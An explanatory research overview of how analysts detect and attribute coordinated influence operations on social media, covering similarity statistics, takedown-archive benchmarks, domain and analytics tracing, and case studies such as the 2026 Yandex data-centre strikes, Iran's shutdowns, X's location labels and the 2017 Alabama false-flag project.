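The simplest measure of similarity counts the items that two accounts have in common. Many studies also discount popular items, since it means little that two people both shared the day's biggest story. A common formula multiplies the number of times an account shared a link by

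log(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that shared the link)

In a study of 1,000 accounts, a link that 500 of them shared has a weight of about 0.7, and a link that five shared has a weight of about 5.3. To compare two accounts, the researcher multiplies their weights for each link, adds up the products, and scales the total to run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same links in the same proportions). If both accounts shared each link once, the popular link adds about 0.5 to the unscaled total and the rare one adds about 28.

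An operation may leave traces in one kind of behaviour and none in another, so it matters which kind investigators examine. In one case study, Pacheco and colleagues looked at Twitter handles, the names that begin with @. When a user changed handles, somebody else could take the old one. Using a log of 54 million requests to Botometer, they found 7,879 accounts that had used the same handle as another account. One group of six accounts passed around seven handles, some supporting Donald Trump and some opposing him. On any given day, each account would have looked like an ordinary partisan, but the group appeared to be running bogus political fundraising campaigns aimed at both sides.

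Researchers also have to decide how close in time two actions must be to count as a match. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) surveys 125 papers and reports time windows ranging from one second to eleven days. Short windows pick out accounts that act almost in unison, while long ones also capture looser, more human coordination. If each window is a calendar day, two posts one second apart on either side of midnight do not count as a match. Overlapping windows avoid this problem but require more computing.

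A test that looks only for accounts sharing the same links within a short time can miss an operation entirely. Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson, in *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, studied how quickly accounts in known campaigns shared the same links. Russian accounts in a 2018 set often did so almost simultaneously. Chinese and Iranian accounts in the 2019 sets showed little or no such coordination compared with the baseline, although accounts in later Chinese and Iranian campaigns did coordinate this way.

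The most contested choice is where to cut off weak ties. Pacheco and colleagues suggest keeping only the top few percent. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, object that any such cut-off is arbitrary and forces a yes-or-no answer onto something that comes in degrees. They use a statistical test to decide which ties are meaningful, whatever their strength. Then they raise the required similarity in small steps and look for groups again at each step. This measures how tightly each group coordinates. A fixed percentage cut-off will also flag some accounts even when nobody coordinated, because every dataset has a top 1% of ties.

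### How much overlap chance would produce

To call a similarity surprising, a researcher needs an estimate of how similar independent accounts would be. Suppose two accounts each share 20 different links, chosen at random from the same pool. The number of links they can be expected to have in common is

20 × 20 ÷ size of the pool

Suppose two unconnected people each share 20 links, picked at random from the same pool. If the pool has 10,000 links, they will have 0.04 links in common on average, and the chance of four or more is about one in 18 million. If both get their news from one outlet that has published 100 links, they will have 4 in common on average, and about 61% of such pairs will have four or more. Four shared links would therefore be very unusual in the first case and ordinary in the second, even though the accounts' behaviour looks the same in both.

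Real links vary in popularity, which raises the expected overlap further. Discounting popular links only partly corrects for this, because an outlet's stories may be rare among all the accounts in a study but common among its regular readers. The formula will then give those stories a high weight, which makes the readers look suspiciously alike.

The number of comparisons also matters. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If each account shared 20 links from the pool of 10,000, chance would give roughly 27,000 pairs with four or more in common. A pair picked out of a large dataset because it looks remarkable is therefore weak evidence of coordination. A group of 30 accounts that all resemble one another is much harder to explain by chance, though a shared interest can still produce it.

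In *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, Wang and colleagues counted interactions between accounts linked to different states and reported that thirteen states' operations were interacting deliberately with one another. That finding did not hold up when Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, re-examined the question using 26 campaigns and a comparison group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics in the same period.

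When Pantè and colleagues totalled the activity by country, some of it looked like cooperation. The operations of Egypt and the UAE seemed connected to Qatar's, and Russia, China and Iran seemed to be pushing similar material. The team then tested whether the operations' accounts interacted more, or were more alike, than the ordinary users in the comparison group. None of the 197 tests, which covered replies, reposts, links, hashtags and wording, gave a statistically significant result. For Egypt, the UAE and Qatar, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so a difference at least as large would turn up nearly half the time if there were no real one.

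This removes the evidence for the earlier claim but does not show that states never cooperate. The Qatari operation in the data had only 29 accounts and the Bangladeshi one had 11, so a test could easily miss a real connection. Pantè and colleagues also warn that they chose the ordinary users by hashtag, so those users' conversations may have been broader or narrower than the operations' own.

### Scores against networks that Twitter removed

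Testing a detector requires accounts already known to be either genuine or part of an operation. The usual source is Twitter's published archive of posts from networks it removed and attributed to states. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used 49 million tweets from this archive, along with tweets from genuine users who had used the same hashtags. The operations were attributed to China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the UAE jointly.

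Luceri and colleagues mainly measure the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen operation account above a randomly chosen genuine one, a measure also used to test Botometer. Guessing scores 0.5. The standard approach of deleting weak ties did poorly, scoring between 0.47 and 0.61 with the settings from earlier studies, depending on the kind of action. After they adjusted the settings to get the best results on this data, it scored between 0.52 and 0.72, but a researcher with no labelled accounts could not make that adjustment.

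Ranking each account by its position in the whole network worked better. An account that resembles many others ranks higher than one that closely resembles a single partner. This raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that really belonged to an operation, by 0.42 on average. Also linking accounts that matched on any of five kinds of action raised the score to 0.83.

Combining several kinds of action helps because operations work in different ways. For each kind of action, the table shows the share of each operation's accounts that had at least one tie. An account with a tie is only a candidate, and the method may not flag it.

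| Kind of tie | China | Cuba | Egypt and UAE | Iran | Russia | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reposts | 12% | 71% | 11% | 22% | 34% | 61% |
| Same reposts | 58% | 94% | 76% | 62% | 59% | 85% |
| Same links | 77% | 44% | 89% | 61% | 94% | 91% |
| Same hashtag sequence | 17% | 82% | 70% | 25% | 60% | 38% |
| Similar text | 32% | 73% | 81% | 64% | 90% | 77% |
| Any of these | 84% | 97% | 96% | 87% | 97% | 96% |

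A study that looked only for fast reposts would have missed nearly nine in ten of the Chinese accounts. If such a study finds no coordination, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

Luceri and colleagues also trained a classifier on the combined network. It scored 0.94, and 96% of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation. But they trained it on some of an operation's accounts and tested it on others, which is easier than recognising a new operation. Operation accounts also made up about 6% of their data. The share is probably lower in most political conversations, which would reduce the precision through the same base-rate problem that affects bot detectors.

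A deeper problem with the labels is that Twitter's way of identifying these accounts "remain[s] opaque", according to Luceri and colleagues. If Twitter found them partly by looking for accounts that shared the same links, a detector that looks for the same thing will score well. Operations that Twitter missed are not in the archive, so nobody knows how the detector would do on them. The test measures how well a method agrees with Twitter, which equals accuracy only if Twitter identified the accounts correctly and the operations it found were typical.

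The comparison group may also distort the results, because the archive contains every tweet from each removed account, but the researchers had at most 100 tweets from each genuine user. The Chinese accounts average about 2,700 tweets each, and the genuine users compared with them average about 46. A user with 46 tweets has far fewer chances to match anybody, so some of the detector's success may come from this difference in tweet counts. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the operations, though they do not single out this one.

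### An account list from court

In a South Korean case, researchers could identify covert accounts without relying on Twitter's labels. Agents of the country's National Intelligence Service ran a covert Twitter campaign to help the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye, win the 2012 presidential election, and later court proceedings made public a list of the accounts. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) studied the 1,008 accounts on the list in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*. Astroturfing is a centrally run campaign whose participants pose as ordinary citizens acting on their own.

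Keller and colleagues expect a coordinated campaign to leave traces because, as in many workplaces, the boss cannot watch everything. Agents post because somebody pays or orders them to, so they look for ways to save effort. A manager can easily count posts, but judging whether each account has a convincing personality takes much longer. Agents therefore tend to post the same text from many accounts at once, and they stop when the working day ends.

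Traces of coordination separated the South Korean accounts from ordinary users better than the individual characteristics that bot detectors rely on. Keller and colleagues then used these traces to find 921 more accounts that they suspect belonged to the campaign, and supported this by reading the messages and checking whether the accounts still existed. No court list confirms those 921, so they remain suspects, though on good grounds. The known and suspected accounts together had only a limited impact on political discussion, as measured by the usual Twitter statistics.

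*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) tested for coordinated posting in 46 campaigns. It linked two accounts if both posted, or both reposted, exactly the same message within one minute of each other. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts had at least one such link. The figure was over 80% for the Internet Research Agency's accounts aimed at the United States, versus about 1% for a similarly sized comparison group of American users.

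Only the South Korean campaign came from outside Twitter's archive, so the problem of circular labels remains for the other 45, though it may be less serious here. GESIS's *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019), an article by the same team, infers from an earlier set of campaigns that Twitter "did not look for co-tweeting as we define it". That makes it less likely that the method is merely rediscovering Twitter's own criterion, but it cannot show how many operations Twitter missed.

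The 1% false positive rate also depends on how many accounts the sample contains, because an account counted as a match if it had even one partner in its own sample. With ten times as many genuine users, each would have ten times as many chances to match somebody, and the rate could rise to nearly 10% if the matches are accidental. A researcher who applies the one-minute rule to millions of accounts should therefore require repeated matches or several partners.

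Schoch and colleagues tested one genuine campaign, in which German influencers and ordinary users posted messages under the hashtag #allesindenArm to encourage vaccination. Its participants posted identical messages about as rarely as randomly chosen users did. This is encouraging, but the participants were writing personal messages. Campaign groups often give their supporters a ready-made text, and a hundred sincere supporters who paste it in the same minute would look like a hundred accounts run by one operator.

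The method can also connect accounts that express very different opinions. The Internet Research Agency ran some accounts that posed as Trump supporters and others that posed as Black Lives Matter activists, and the method placed both kinds in the same network because some of them had posted the same messages.

These results come from campaigns that ended by early 2021, when writing many versions of one message still took an agent's time. Language models can now do this with almost no effort, which removes one of the reasons Keller and colleagues gave for expecting identical posts. Other traces, such as shared links and working hours, are harder to disguise this way because the campaign still has to promote something and its staff still work regular hours. Mannocci and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much generative AI will change coordination. Some researchers have begun to build small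 simulated networks in which language models play both ordinary and coordinated users, so that they can test detectors on data where the coordinated accounts are known.

### Open coordination and hidden coordination

Even a perfect detector of coordination would flag many genuine people. Mannocci and colleagues treat authenticity and harm as separate questions from coordination, and they give contrasting examples. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa and not attend, which left many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as CIB, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook's users. Some protesters in the Arab Spring hid their identities to avoid reprisals. Their accounts were inauthentic in a sense, but few people would call their campaign an influence operation.

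Researchers have no good way to tell whether coordinated accounts are authentic. According to Mannocci and colleagues, studies have judged this almost entirely by whether the accounts look automated, usually with a bot score. Such a score can easily miss an operation whose staff type the posts themselves. Mannocci and colleagues suggest other signs, including how complete and credible a profile is, whether it is consistent across platforms, and how closely it resembles accounts that a platform has already removed.

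*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) reports that known patterns reliably distinguish disinformation campaigns from the regular coordination found on Twitter, but that performance drops for unfamiliar campaigns and for legitimate communities. Nizzoli and colleagues cite the paper for a stronger claim, that earlier approaches could not separate activists and fans from inauthentic networks.

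Schoch and colleagues criticise the choice of communities in that test: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament and academics. Staff often run politicians' accounts, so these are poor stand-ins for ordinary citizens. The criticism is fair, but party offices and campaign teams also take part in political disputes, and a detector that mistakes them for covert networks would be unreliable in such disputes.

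Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues studied the 2019 UK election in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025, first published in a journal in 2022). They compared very active accounts by which tweets they had retweeted, kept the strongest 1% of ties, and labeled the accounts those ties connected as coordinated. This method identified 1,192 of the 205,277 accounts that had retweeted something in the sample.

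The coordinated accounts retweeted sooner, an average of 259 minutes after the original tweet, compared with 354 minutes for other accounts. Each also drew slightly more further retweets, an average of 0.61 compared with 0.53. Cinelli and colleagues had to infer these counts because Twitter did not record who had retweeted from whom. Coordinated accounts appeared mostly in small chains of retweets and made up a smaller share of larger chains. Cinelli and colleagues suggest that coordination helps a message at the start, while ordinary users determine how far it spreads.

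Cinelli and colleagues call the behaviour inauthentic in their title, but their method does not test for that. Party volunteers who follow the same politicians and loyally retweet them would also have met its criteria for coordination, and they would have been quick to retweet too. Cinelli and colleagues list separating manipulation from grassroots activity as an open problem.

*Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations* (Minici, Cinus and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence of deception because it also examines what the flagged accounts were doing. The team collected 17.8 million posts on X from May to July 2024 that mentioned the US presidential election, written by 2.7 million users. They compared accounts by the links they shared in May and, using a strict cut-off, found a dense group of 34 accounts. Searches of June and July added six more.

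Of the first 34 accounts, 15 had the same sentence in their profiles, including the same misspelling of "click". The group promoted a YouTube channel and a few mock news sites that favoured the Republican candidate, and four of the sites were copies of one another. Four accounts posted AI-generated images. Three users posted the same picture as though each had found it independently. By 25 October, X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts and restricted two.

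Many of the accounts share a misspelt profile and promote cloned news sites. This evidence does not depend on the top-percentile cut-off, which would have flagged some accounts whether or not they were coordinated. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for so many accounts to do both, so the case for one operator, or several working together, is strong. Minici and colleagues do not identify the operator, and the evidence would fit a political operation as well as someone making money from website visits.

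The group's effect is also uncertain. More than 500 accounts had shared the sites by 1 July, and at one stage posts linking to them averaged 5,600 a day. Minici and colleagues interpret this as the campaign gaining momentum among ordinary users, which is possible. But several hundred accounts producing thousands of posts a day is a lot of activity per account, and some of the sharers may have been other members of the network that a deliberately cautious method had left out.

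### How close these methods come to an operator

Mannocci and colleagues say that attributing coordination is harder than detecting it, and they recommend working with platforms, which hold data that public posts do not contain. Similar behaviour can suggest that one person or team controls a set of accounts, but it does not show who they are.

Public posts can sometimes connect a network to an operator whom somebody else has already named. Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson found that earlier and later campaigns from the same country had many links in common, which suggests that each pair was one continuing operation. A researcher who finds a new network sharing a known operation's links could make a similar argument. The new attribution then depends partly on the earlier one, and the researcher needs to check who else shares those links to avoid repeating Hamilton 68's mistake.

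The news reports on the Georgia and Ben-Gvir cases leave out how often ordinary users in the same argument post within seconds of one another or use similar wording. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell how strongly those patterns indicate coordination.

### What researchers can still collect

Much of this research depended on data that outsiders can no longer get on the same terms. Most of the studies surveyed by Mannocci and colleagues used Twitter (now X), which for some years let academics search its archive for free. Luceri and colleagues also took the genuine users in their tests from Twitter. In 2023, X replaced free research access with paid plans, which cost far more than most university teams can afford for samples of this size. For the 2024 election study, Minici and colleagues gathered posts through X's ordinary website instead.

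In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram and to see which pages shared the same link at about the same time. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, also covers public posts, but only researchers at academic or non-profit institutions can apply for access, which excludes most newsrooms.

These changes make it harder to find suspicious accounts and to build a comparison group. Someone who spots 40 accounts posting the same text can often save the posts by hand, but showing that ordinary users in the same conversation rarely post identical text takes a large sample of the conversation.

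The EU's Digital Services Act goes some way in the other direction. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, including some at non-profit organisations, can ask a platform directly for data that is already public.
- Researchers at recognised research organisations can apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status and request data that is not public. This route opened in October 2025.

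Researchers with vetted access could check a network found in public posts against the platform's internal records of the same accounts, which the studies above could not do. Applicants have to show that they need the data and can protect it, and a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets.

Researchers have not always received the access they are legally entitled to. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Both routes are also meant for research on systemic risks within the EU, such as threats to elections there, so a team checking the claims about Georgia's race for governor would struggle to qualify.

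## Tracing operators through public records

Public posts can show that a group of accounts works together, but they seldom show who runs it, so open-source investigators look for traces outside the platform. Many operations send their audience to a website, which somebody had to register, host and pay for. An investigator takes a detail left by one of these steps, such as an email address, searches for other places where it appears, and repeats the search with each new detail until a record names a person or an organisation.

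Among the 59 reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 61% analysed the websites that accounts linked to, but only 20% looked for connections between websites and 15% looked up who owned them.

### What each link is worth

A shared trace is good evidence of a shared operator only if strangers would be unlikely to share it.

| Trace | What it can connect | Innocent explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
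| Domain registration | A website to a person or firm | A web designer registered it for a client, or the owner gave somebody else's name | Strong if the email or phone number also appears elsewhere, weak for a name alone |
| Shared IP address | Two websites to one server | Cheap hosting puts many unrelated sites on one server | Weak, unless few sites share the address |
| Analytics tag | Two websites to one account | Somebody copied the page, or one agency serves both owners | Strong once the investigator has ruled out copying |
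| Company records | A firm to its directors and owners | Two people have the same name, or a director only lends a name | Strong for ownership, weak for who ordered the work |
| Advertising payments | Adverts to whoever paid | An agency paid for a client | Strong, but outsiders rarely see them |
| Language errors | Writers to a mother tongue | Emigrants and translation software make the same errors | Weak |
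| Working hours | Accounts to a time zone | Other countries keep the same hours, or software schedules the posts | Weak |

Anyone who registers a web address has to give contact details, and a public lookup service called WHOIS used to display them. Since European privacy rules changed in 2018, most registrars have hidden the details of private individuals. Investigators therefore also search archived records, which may show an email address that the owner has since hidden.

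Smith and colleagues illustrate the method with fondfbr.ru, the source of a fabricated story that Ukraine had forcibly deported children to Spain. Its WHOIS record lists the owner as a private person and the registrar as REG.RU, a large Russian company. The site shares its IP address with about 1,700 others. It gets a new security certificate about every 90 days from Let's Encrypt, a free service that does not check identity. Smith and colleagues accept that each detail has innocent explanations but argue that the combination makes a coordinated operation more likely.

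The combination is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a small budget would explain nearly all of it. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates lasted 90 days for every user, and hundreds of millions of websites use the service. The best evidence about the site is its open ownership by the Foundation for Combating Repression, which Yevgeny Prigozhin established.

Their other example is much stronger. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, looked for websites that got around the ban. It started with addresses that RT's social media accounts were promoting. It then compared each site's technical records with those of known RT sites, and counted the site as part of RT's network only if at least two indicators matched. Some sites used RT's own name server, a computer that directs visitors to the right address.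 RT had also registered many of the sites within weeks of the ban.

A rule that requires two matches works best when the matches are independent. Two customers of one hosting company may share both an IP address and a name server, so those two matches can amount to one piece of evidence. A shared analytics tag comes from a different source and would add more evidence.

An analytics tag is a short code in a web page that reports visits to the owner's account with a service such as Google Analytics. Two sites with the same tag send their visitor data to the same account. But copying a whole page also copies its tag, so a fake newspaper site can carry the real newspaper's tag. Google's older codes also contained an account number, which let investigators link different sites to one owner. The codes that replaced them in 2023 lack this number, so investigators now rely more on archived pages.

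Payments are often the best evidence, according to Smith and colleagues, but usually only companies and law enforcement can see them. In 2017 Facebook disclosed that the Internet Research Agency had paid for some of its political adverts in roubles, which no outsider could have discovered. Facebook's public library of political adverts now names a payer for each, but the advertiser supplies that name.

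Company registers can show who owns a public relations firm, but rarely who hired it. This matters because companies that specialise in public relations, marketing and strategic communication account for about 21% of the attributed operations in the Disinfodex database of takedowns, more than any other category. Pamment and Smith note that platform data cannot identify the client, and that doing so would require financial trails or private messages.

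Language errors appear as evidence in about a quarter of the reports reviewed, and the timing of posts in 31%. Russian has no equivalent of "the", so Russian speakers often leave it out in English, but so do speakers of Polish and Ukrainian. Posting hours that fit Moscow also fit Istanbul, Baghdad, Riyadh and Nairobi, which share its time zone. Holidays narrow the location a little, since an account that regularly goes quiet on Russian public holidays probably isn't run from Nairobi. Operators can also choose their language and posting hours, and language models have made fluent English easy to produce.

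Publication times can also show that a story did not start where outlets claimed. At least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets ran a false report that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other. The state news agency RIA Novosti credited the Telegram channel of a propagandist, Andrey Marochko, but another agency, TASS, had published the story before he posted it. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign of central coordination. However, Marochko may have given the story to TASS before posting it himself, so the order of publication shows only that the story did not begin with his post.

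### When several reports have one source

A researcher who can't follow such a trail can still name an operator by repeating another organisation's attribution. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports from 2017 to 2020 that examined specific operations. Of the 55 that named an actor, 36 either cited another organisation's attribution or only added evidence to one.

That organisation was often a platform. The analysis company Graphika, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and Stanford's Internet Observatory together wrote about half of the reports. Facebook and Twitter told these groups about takedowns in advance so that their reports could appear alongside the announcements. The platforms usually pointed them to public examples of an operation's posts but withheld the technical data.

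Some researchers disclose that they relied on a platform's attribution or could not verify it. A Stanford report on operations by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, opens by crediting the attribution to Facebook. In 2020 Graphika wrote that it did not have enough evidence to verify a platform's attribution of another network to Russian military intelligence. But only ten of the 59 reports gave a confidence level, eight of them high and two medium. The others that named an actor presented the attribution as fact, including some whose writers said they could not verify it.

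Suppose a platform names the wrong culprit in one case out of ten. If a second team, equally fallible, works from separate evidence, both will be wrong in only one case out of a hundred. If the second team instead adopts the platform's conclusion, the risk stays at one in ten, however many newspapers quote them both. To check whether reports are independent, an investigator can trace each one back to its evidence and ask what it would still establish if the platform had said nothing.

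Researchers who start from a platform's conclusion may also find what they expect. Pamment and Smith add that those with privileged access have a reason not to contradict the company that grants it. Some private intelligence companies take their findings to journalists to win customers or for political purposes.

An inherited attribution may still be correct. A platform's login records may be better evidence than anything an outsider could find, in which case one source is enough. Outsiders can also find independent evidence. The security company FireEye tied one network to Iran through website registration data and links between accounts and Iranian phone numbers, which other investigators could in principle check.

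### Did strikes on Yandex silence Russian bots?

Many posts can also rely on the same chart for evidence. Ukrainian drones struck Yandex data centers in Sasovo on 8 October 2026, in the Kaluga region on 9 October and in Vladimir on 11 October. Allnutt (2026) reported in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* that President Zelenskyy told a conference in Warsaw the next day that "it suddenly became a little easier to breathe" on many platforms because there were fewer bots. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers* that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections.

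Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* (2026) examined six of the most widely shared posts. The posts, which had 6.3 million views between them, claimed that accounts supporting the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), Donald Trump or the British party Reform UK had gone quiet. The most cited chart came from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and publishes statistics on it. It showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling on 11 October to 0.4% of its recent peak.

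Most bot traffic from Yandex's network comes from its search crawler, not from social media accounts. InternetUA's *Після ударів по дата-центрах Яндекса різко впав бот-трафік* (2026) interpreted the drop in this traffic after strikes on Yandex's data centers as a sharp reduction in Russian disinformation bot activity. It also reported that bots made 99.6% of the network's requests over a 48-hour period, as expected from a network that mainly runs a crawler. One version of the traffic chart, with 674,000 views, appeared next to Reform UK's logo, though it contained no data about the party.

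Some of the corrections made a similar mistake. According to Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026), search crawling stopped but malicious bots moved to other networks. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches after Ukraine strikes Yandex* reported 170 million relocated automated attacks as disinformation traffic. But automated attacks are not political posts, so these figures cannot show that propaganda accounts kept working, just as the original chart could not show that they had stopped.

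Other charts did count posts. i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026) reported that users pointed to a drop on X in phrases such as "Free Palestine", but researchers said some graphs included an unfinished day. If people post at a steady rate, a graph made at noon will show a 50% fall from the day before.

Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a chart in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then by 56%. The chart had no platform or source listed. He called it telling "if confirmed", but the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity.

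Graphika tested this against its own maps of online communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published the previous Sunday. In the preceding 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%.

The comparison is good evidence against a collapse but weaker evidence against a small Russian presence, because losing 50 average accounts would have reduced the total by only about 5%, well within normal variation. Graphika also found that none of the communities named in the viral posts lost their active accounts or heaviest posters. If Russian bots had been doing much of the posting from Yandex's servers, some of the most active accounts should have disappeared.

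Studies disagree about whether drone strikes on Yandex data centers disrupted Russian bot networks. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, found that Russia-linked networks had kept their weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, reported a sharp fall in the activity of suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram, according to the Ukrainian news site Texty (2026, *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*). A month later, the Ukrainian research group CAT-UA found that pro-Kremlin messaging on three of five topics had fallen on 8 and 11 October. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) called these indirect signs of a partial dip.

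These findings may not conflict with Graphika's, which also saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces. A dip there could also have ordinary causes. Genuine Russian users may have posted less while services were down, and propagandists may have dropped their usual topics to discuss the strikes. The dip could also be due to chance. If each topic were equally likely to rise or fall on any day, independently of the others, at least three of the five would fall on both days about one time in ten, so the size of the falls matters more than their number. The government's finding deserves some extra caution because the president had already announced the same conclusion.

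DiResta's *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026) notes that the outage and the chart were both real, but much of the apparent confirmation came from anecdotes about how social media felt. She also blames shrinking access to data, which makes such claims harder to check. The evidence so far rules out a mass disappearance of bots from the Western communities in the viral posts, but a brief, partial dip in Russian-language ones remains possible.

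### How to test a claim about an outage

An outage can be good evidence because the operator doesn't control it. To use it, an investigator needs the following:

1. **A mechanism.** The outage must cut off something the accounts depend on. An operator who poses as a German voter probably connects through a German proxy, though the software could still be on a Yandex server.
2. **A list of named accounts, fixed beforehand.** Otherwise the investigator can choose accounts because they went quiet.
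3. **A baseline.** This should cover complete days and the same days of the week, over enough weeks to show the normal variation.
4. **A comparison group.** These are similar accounts in the same debate that nobody suspects, since a big news event can change how much everybody posts.

With these in hand, the effect is

(suspects silent during the outage − suspects normally silent) − (others silent during the outage − others normally silent)

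where each term is a share of its group. Suppose that an investigator has listed 80 suspects. In a normal week 4 of them are silent, and during the outage 60 are. In a comparison group of 800, 40 are normally silent and 56 are during the outage. The suspects' silent share rose by 70 percentage points and the comparison group's by 2, which leaves an effect of 68 points. It would be hard to explain that by chance.

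Without a list of suspects made before the outage, the same 60 silent accounts may mean nothing. If 5% of accounts are normally silent in a given week, a debate with 10,000 accounts would have 500 silent ones, so anyone looking for them would find many. It also helps to check whether the suspects return when the service does, and whether they go silent in the next outage.

### Accounts that went quiet with Iran's internet

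Iran's internet shutdowns have produced better evidence than the Yandex strikes. In June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran's connection to the outside world largely collapsed. The UK Defence Journal, a news website, reported that dozens of X accounts supporting Scottish independence had stopped posting. British media reported the same thing during another shutdown in January 2026.

The mechanism is much more plausible here than in the Yandex case, because a national shutdown cuts off people as well as servers, and a voter in Glasgow has no reason to stop posting when Iran goes offline. Accounts that go quiet in two separate shutdowns are also harder to explain by chance. Meta had already traced a network of fake Scottish accounts to Iran, which was an earlier reason for suspicion.

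The strength of this evidence depends on how observers chose the accounts. A list drawn up after the first shutdown may include accounts chosen because they went silent, but the second shutdown is a fair test of the same list. Silence during a shutdown is at most evidence of where an account's operator is. It does not show whether the Iranian state runs the account, and it is not evidence about other supporters of Scottish independence, most of whom kept posting.

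An account that stays active during an internet shutdown in Iran proves little about whether the state runs it. Iran exempts some officials and loyalists from its filtering, so a state operator may keep a connection when ordinary people lose theirs. An operation could also have staff abroad or schedule its posts in advance from a foreign server.

### X's country labels

In November 2025, X introduced a panel that shows the country or region where the company believes an account is based. Within hours, users found that prominent accounts with patriotic American names appeared to be based outside the United States. X placed one of them, MAGA Nation, which had nearly 400,000 followers, in eastern Europe. People on each political side then searched for foreign accounts on the other.

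X's location labels are useful because they draw on internal data that outsiders otherwise never see. If an account claims to belong to a mother in Texas and X consistently places it in Bangladesh, that is fairly good evidence that the identity is false. But this supports only the least precise kind of attribution, "actors based in Bangladesh". X pays popular accounts for engagement, so somebody there may be running an American political account for the money, without a sponsor.

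The labels are also sometimes wrong. Travel, virtual private networks (VPNs) that route a connection through another country, and outdated records of an internet address's country can cause errors. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, acknowledged errors, particularly for older accounts. One Palestinian journalist, whose label placed him in Poland, posted a video of himself in Gaza. Many people there connect through foreign mobile plans, which may explain the error.

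Iran's government blocks X, so ordinary Iranians reach it through VPNs and were often labeled as being in other countries, while some officials and government supporters with unfiltered connections were labeled as being in Iran.

Even rare errors in X's location labels matter when people search for foreign accounts. If X mislabelled 1% of 100,000 accounts run by Americans, 1,000 Americans would appear to be foreign. A label is a reason to examine an account's other traces, and it is stronger evidence when it has stayed the same for months and is consistent with those traces. Operators have adapted to location checks before, and one who wants an American label can try to get it by using an American internet connection.

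### Americans who posed as Russians

Somebody could have planted any of the traces described so far. The best-documented American example comes from the 2017 US Senate special election in Alabama, between Republican Roy Moore and Democrat Doug Jones.

In October 2017 Moore's Twitter account suddenly gained thousands of followers, many with Russian-language profiles. News outlets reported the influx, and it looked to some as though Russia was helping him. In December 2018 The New York Times reported on an internal document from a small project that had worked against Moore. The document described an elaborate "false flag" operation to plant the idea that a Russian botnet was amplifying his campaign. The project's $100,000 budget came from an organisation to which LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had given $750,000. Hoffman apologised and said he had not known about the project.

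One participant was Jonathon Morgan, chief executive of New Knowledge, a company that studied online disinformation. He had helped create the Hamilton 68 dashboard, and his company had just co-written a report on the Internet Research Agency for the Senate Intelligence Committee. Morgan told The New York Times that he had taken part in a small experiment to learn how such tactics work, and that he did not recall the botnet ruse. It is therefore still somewhat disputed whether the project bought the followers or its document exaggerated. Facebook suspended the accounts of Morgan and several others for coordinated inauthentic behavior connected to the election.

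The New York Times reported on a second project in January 2019. Its "Dry Alabama" pages appeared to come from pro-Moore Baptists who wanted to ban alcohol, and were meant to put off moderate Republicans. Jones won by about 22,000 votes, but there is no good evidence that either project changed the result.

In October 2017 an investigator could have established that many of Moore's new followers looked fake and had arrived together. That evidence was consistent with a Russian operation to help Moore, his own campaign trying to look popular, or an opponent trying to embarrass him. Anybody can buy followers for someone else's account, so the followers were very weak evidence of who was behind the operation.

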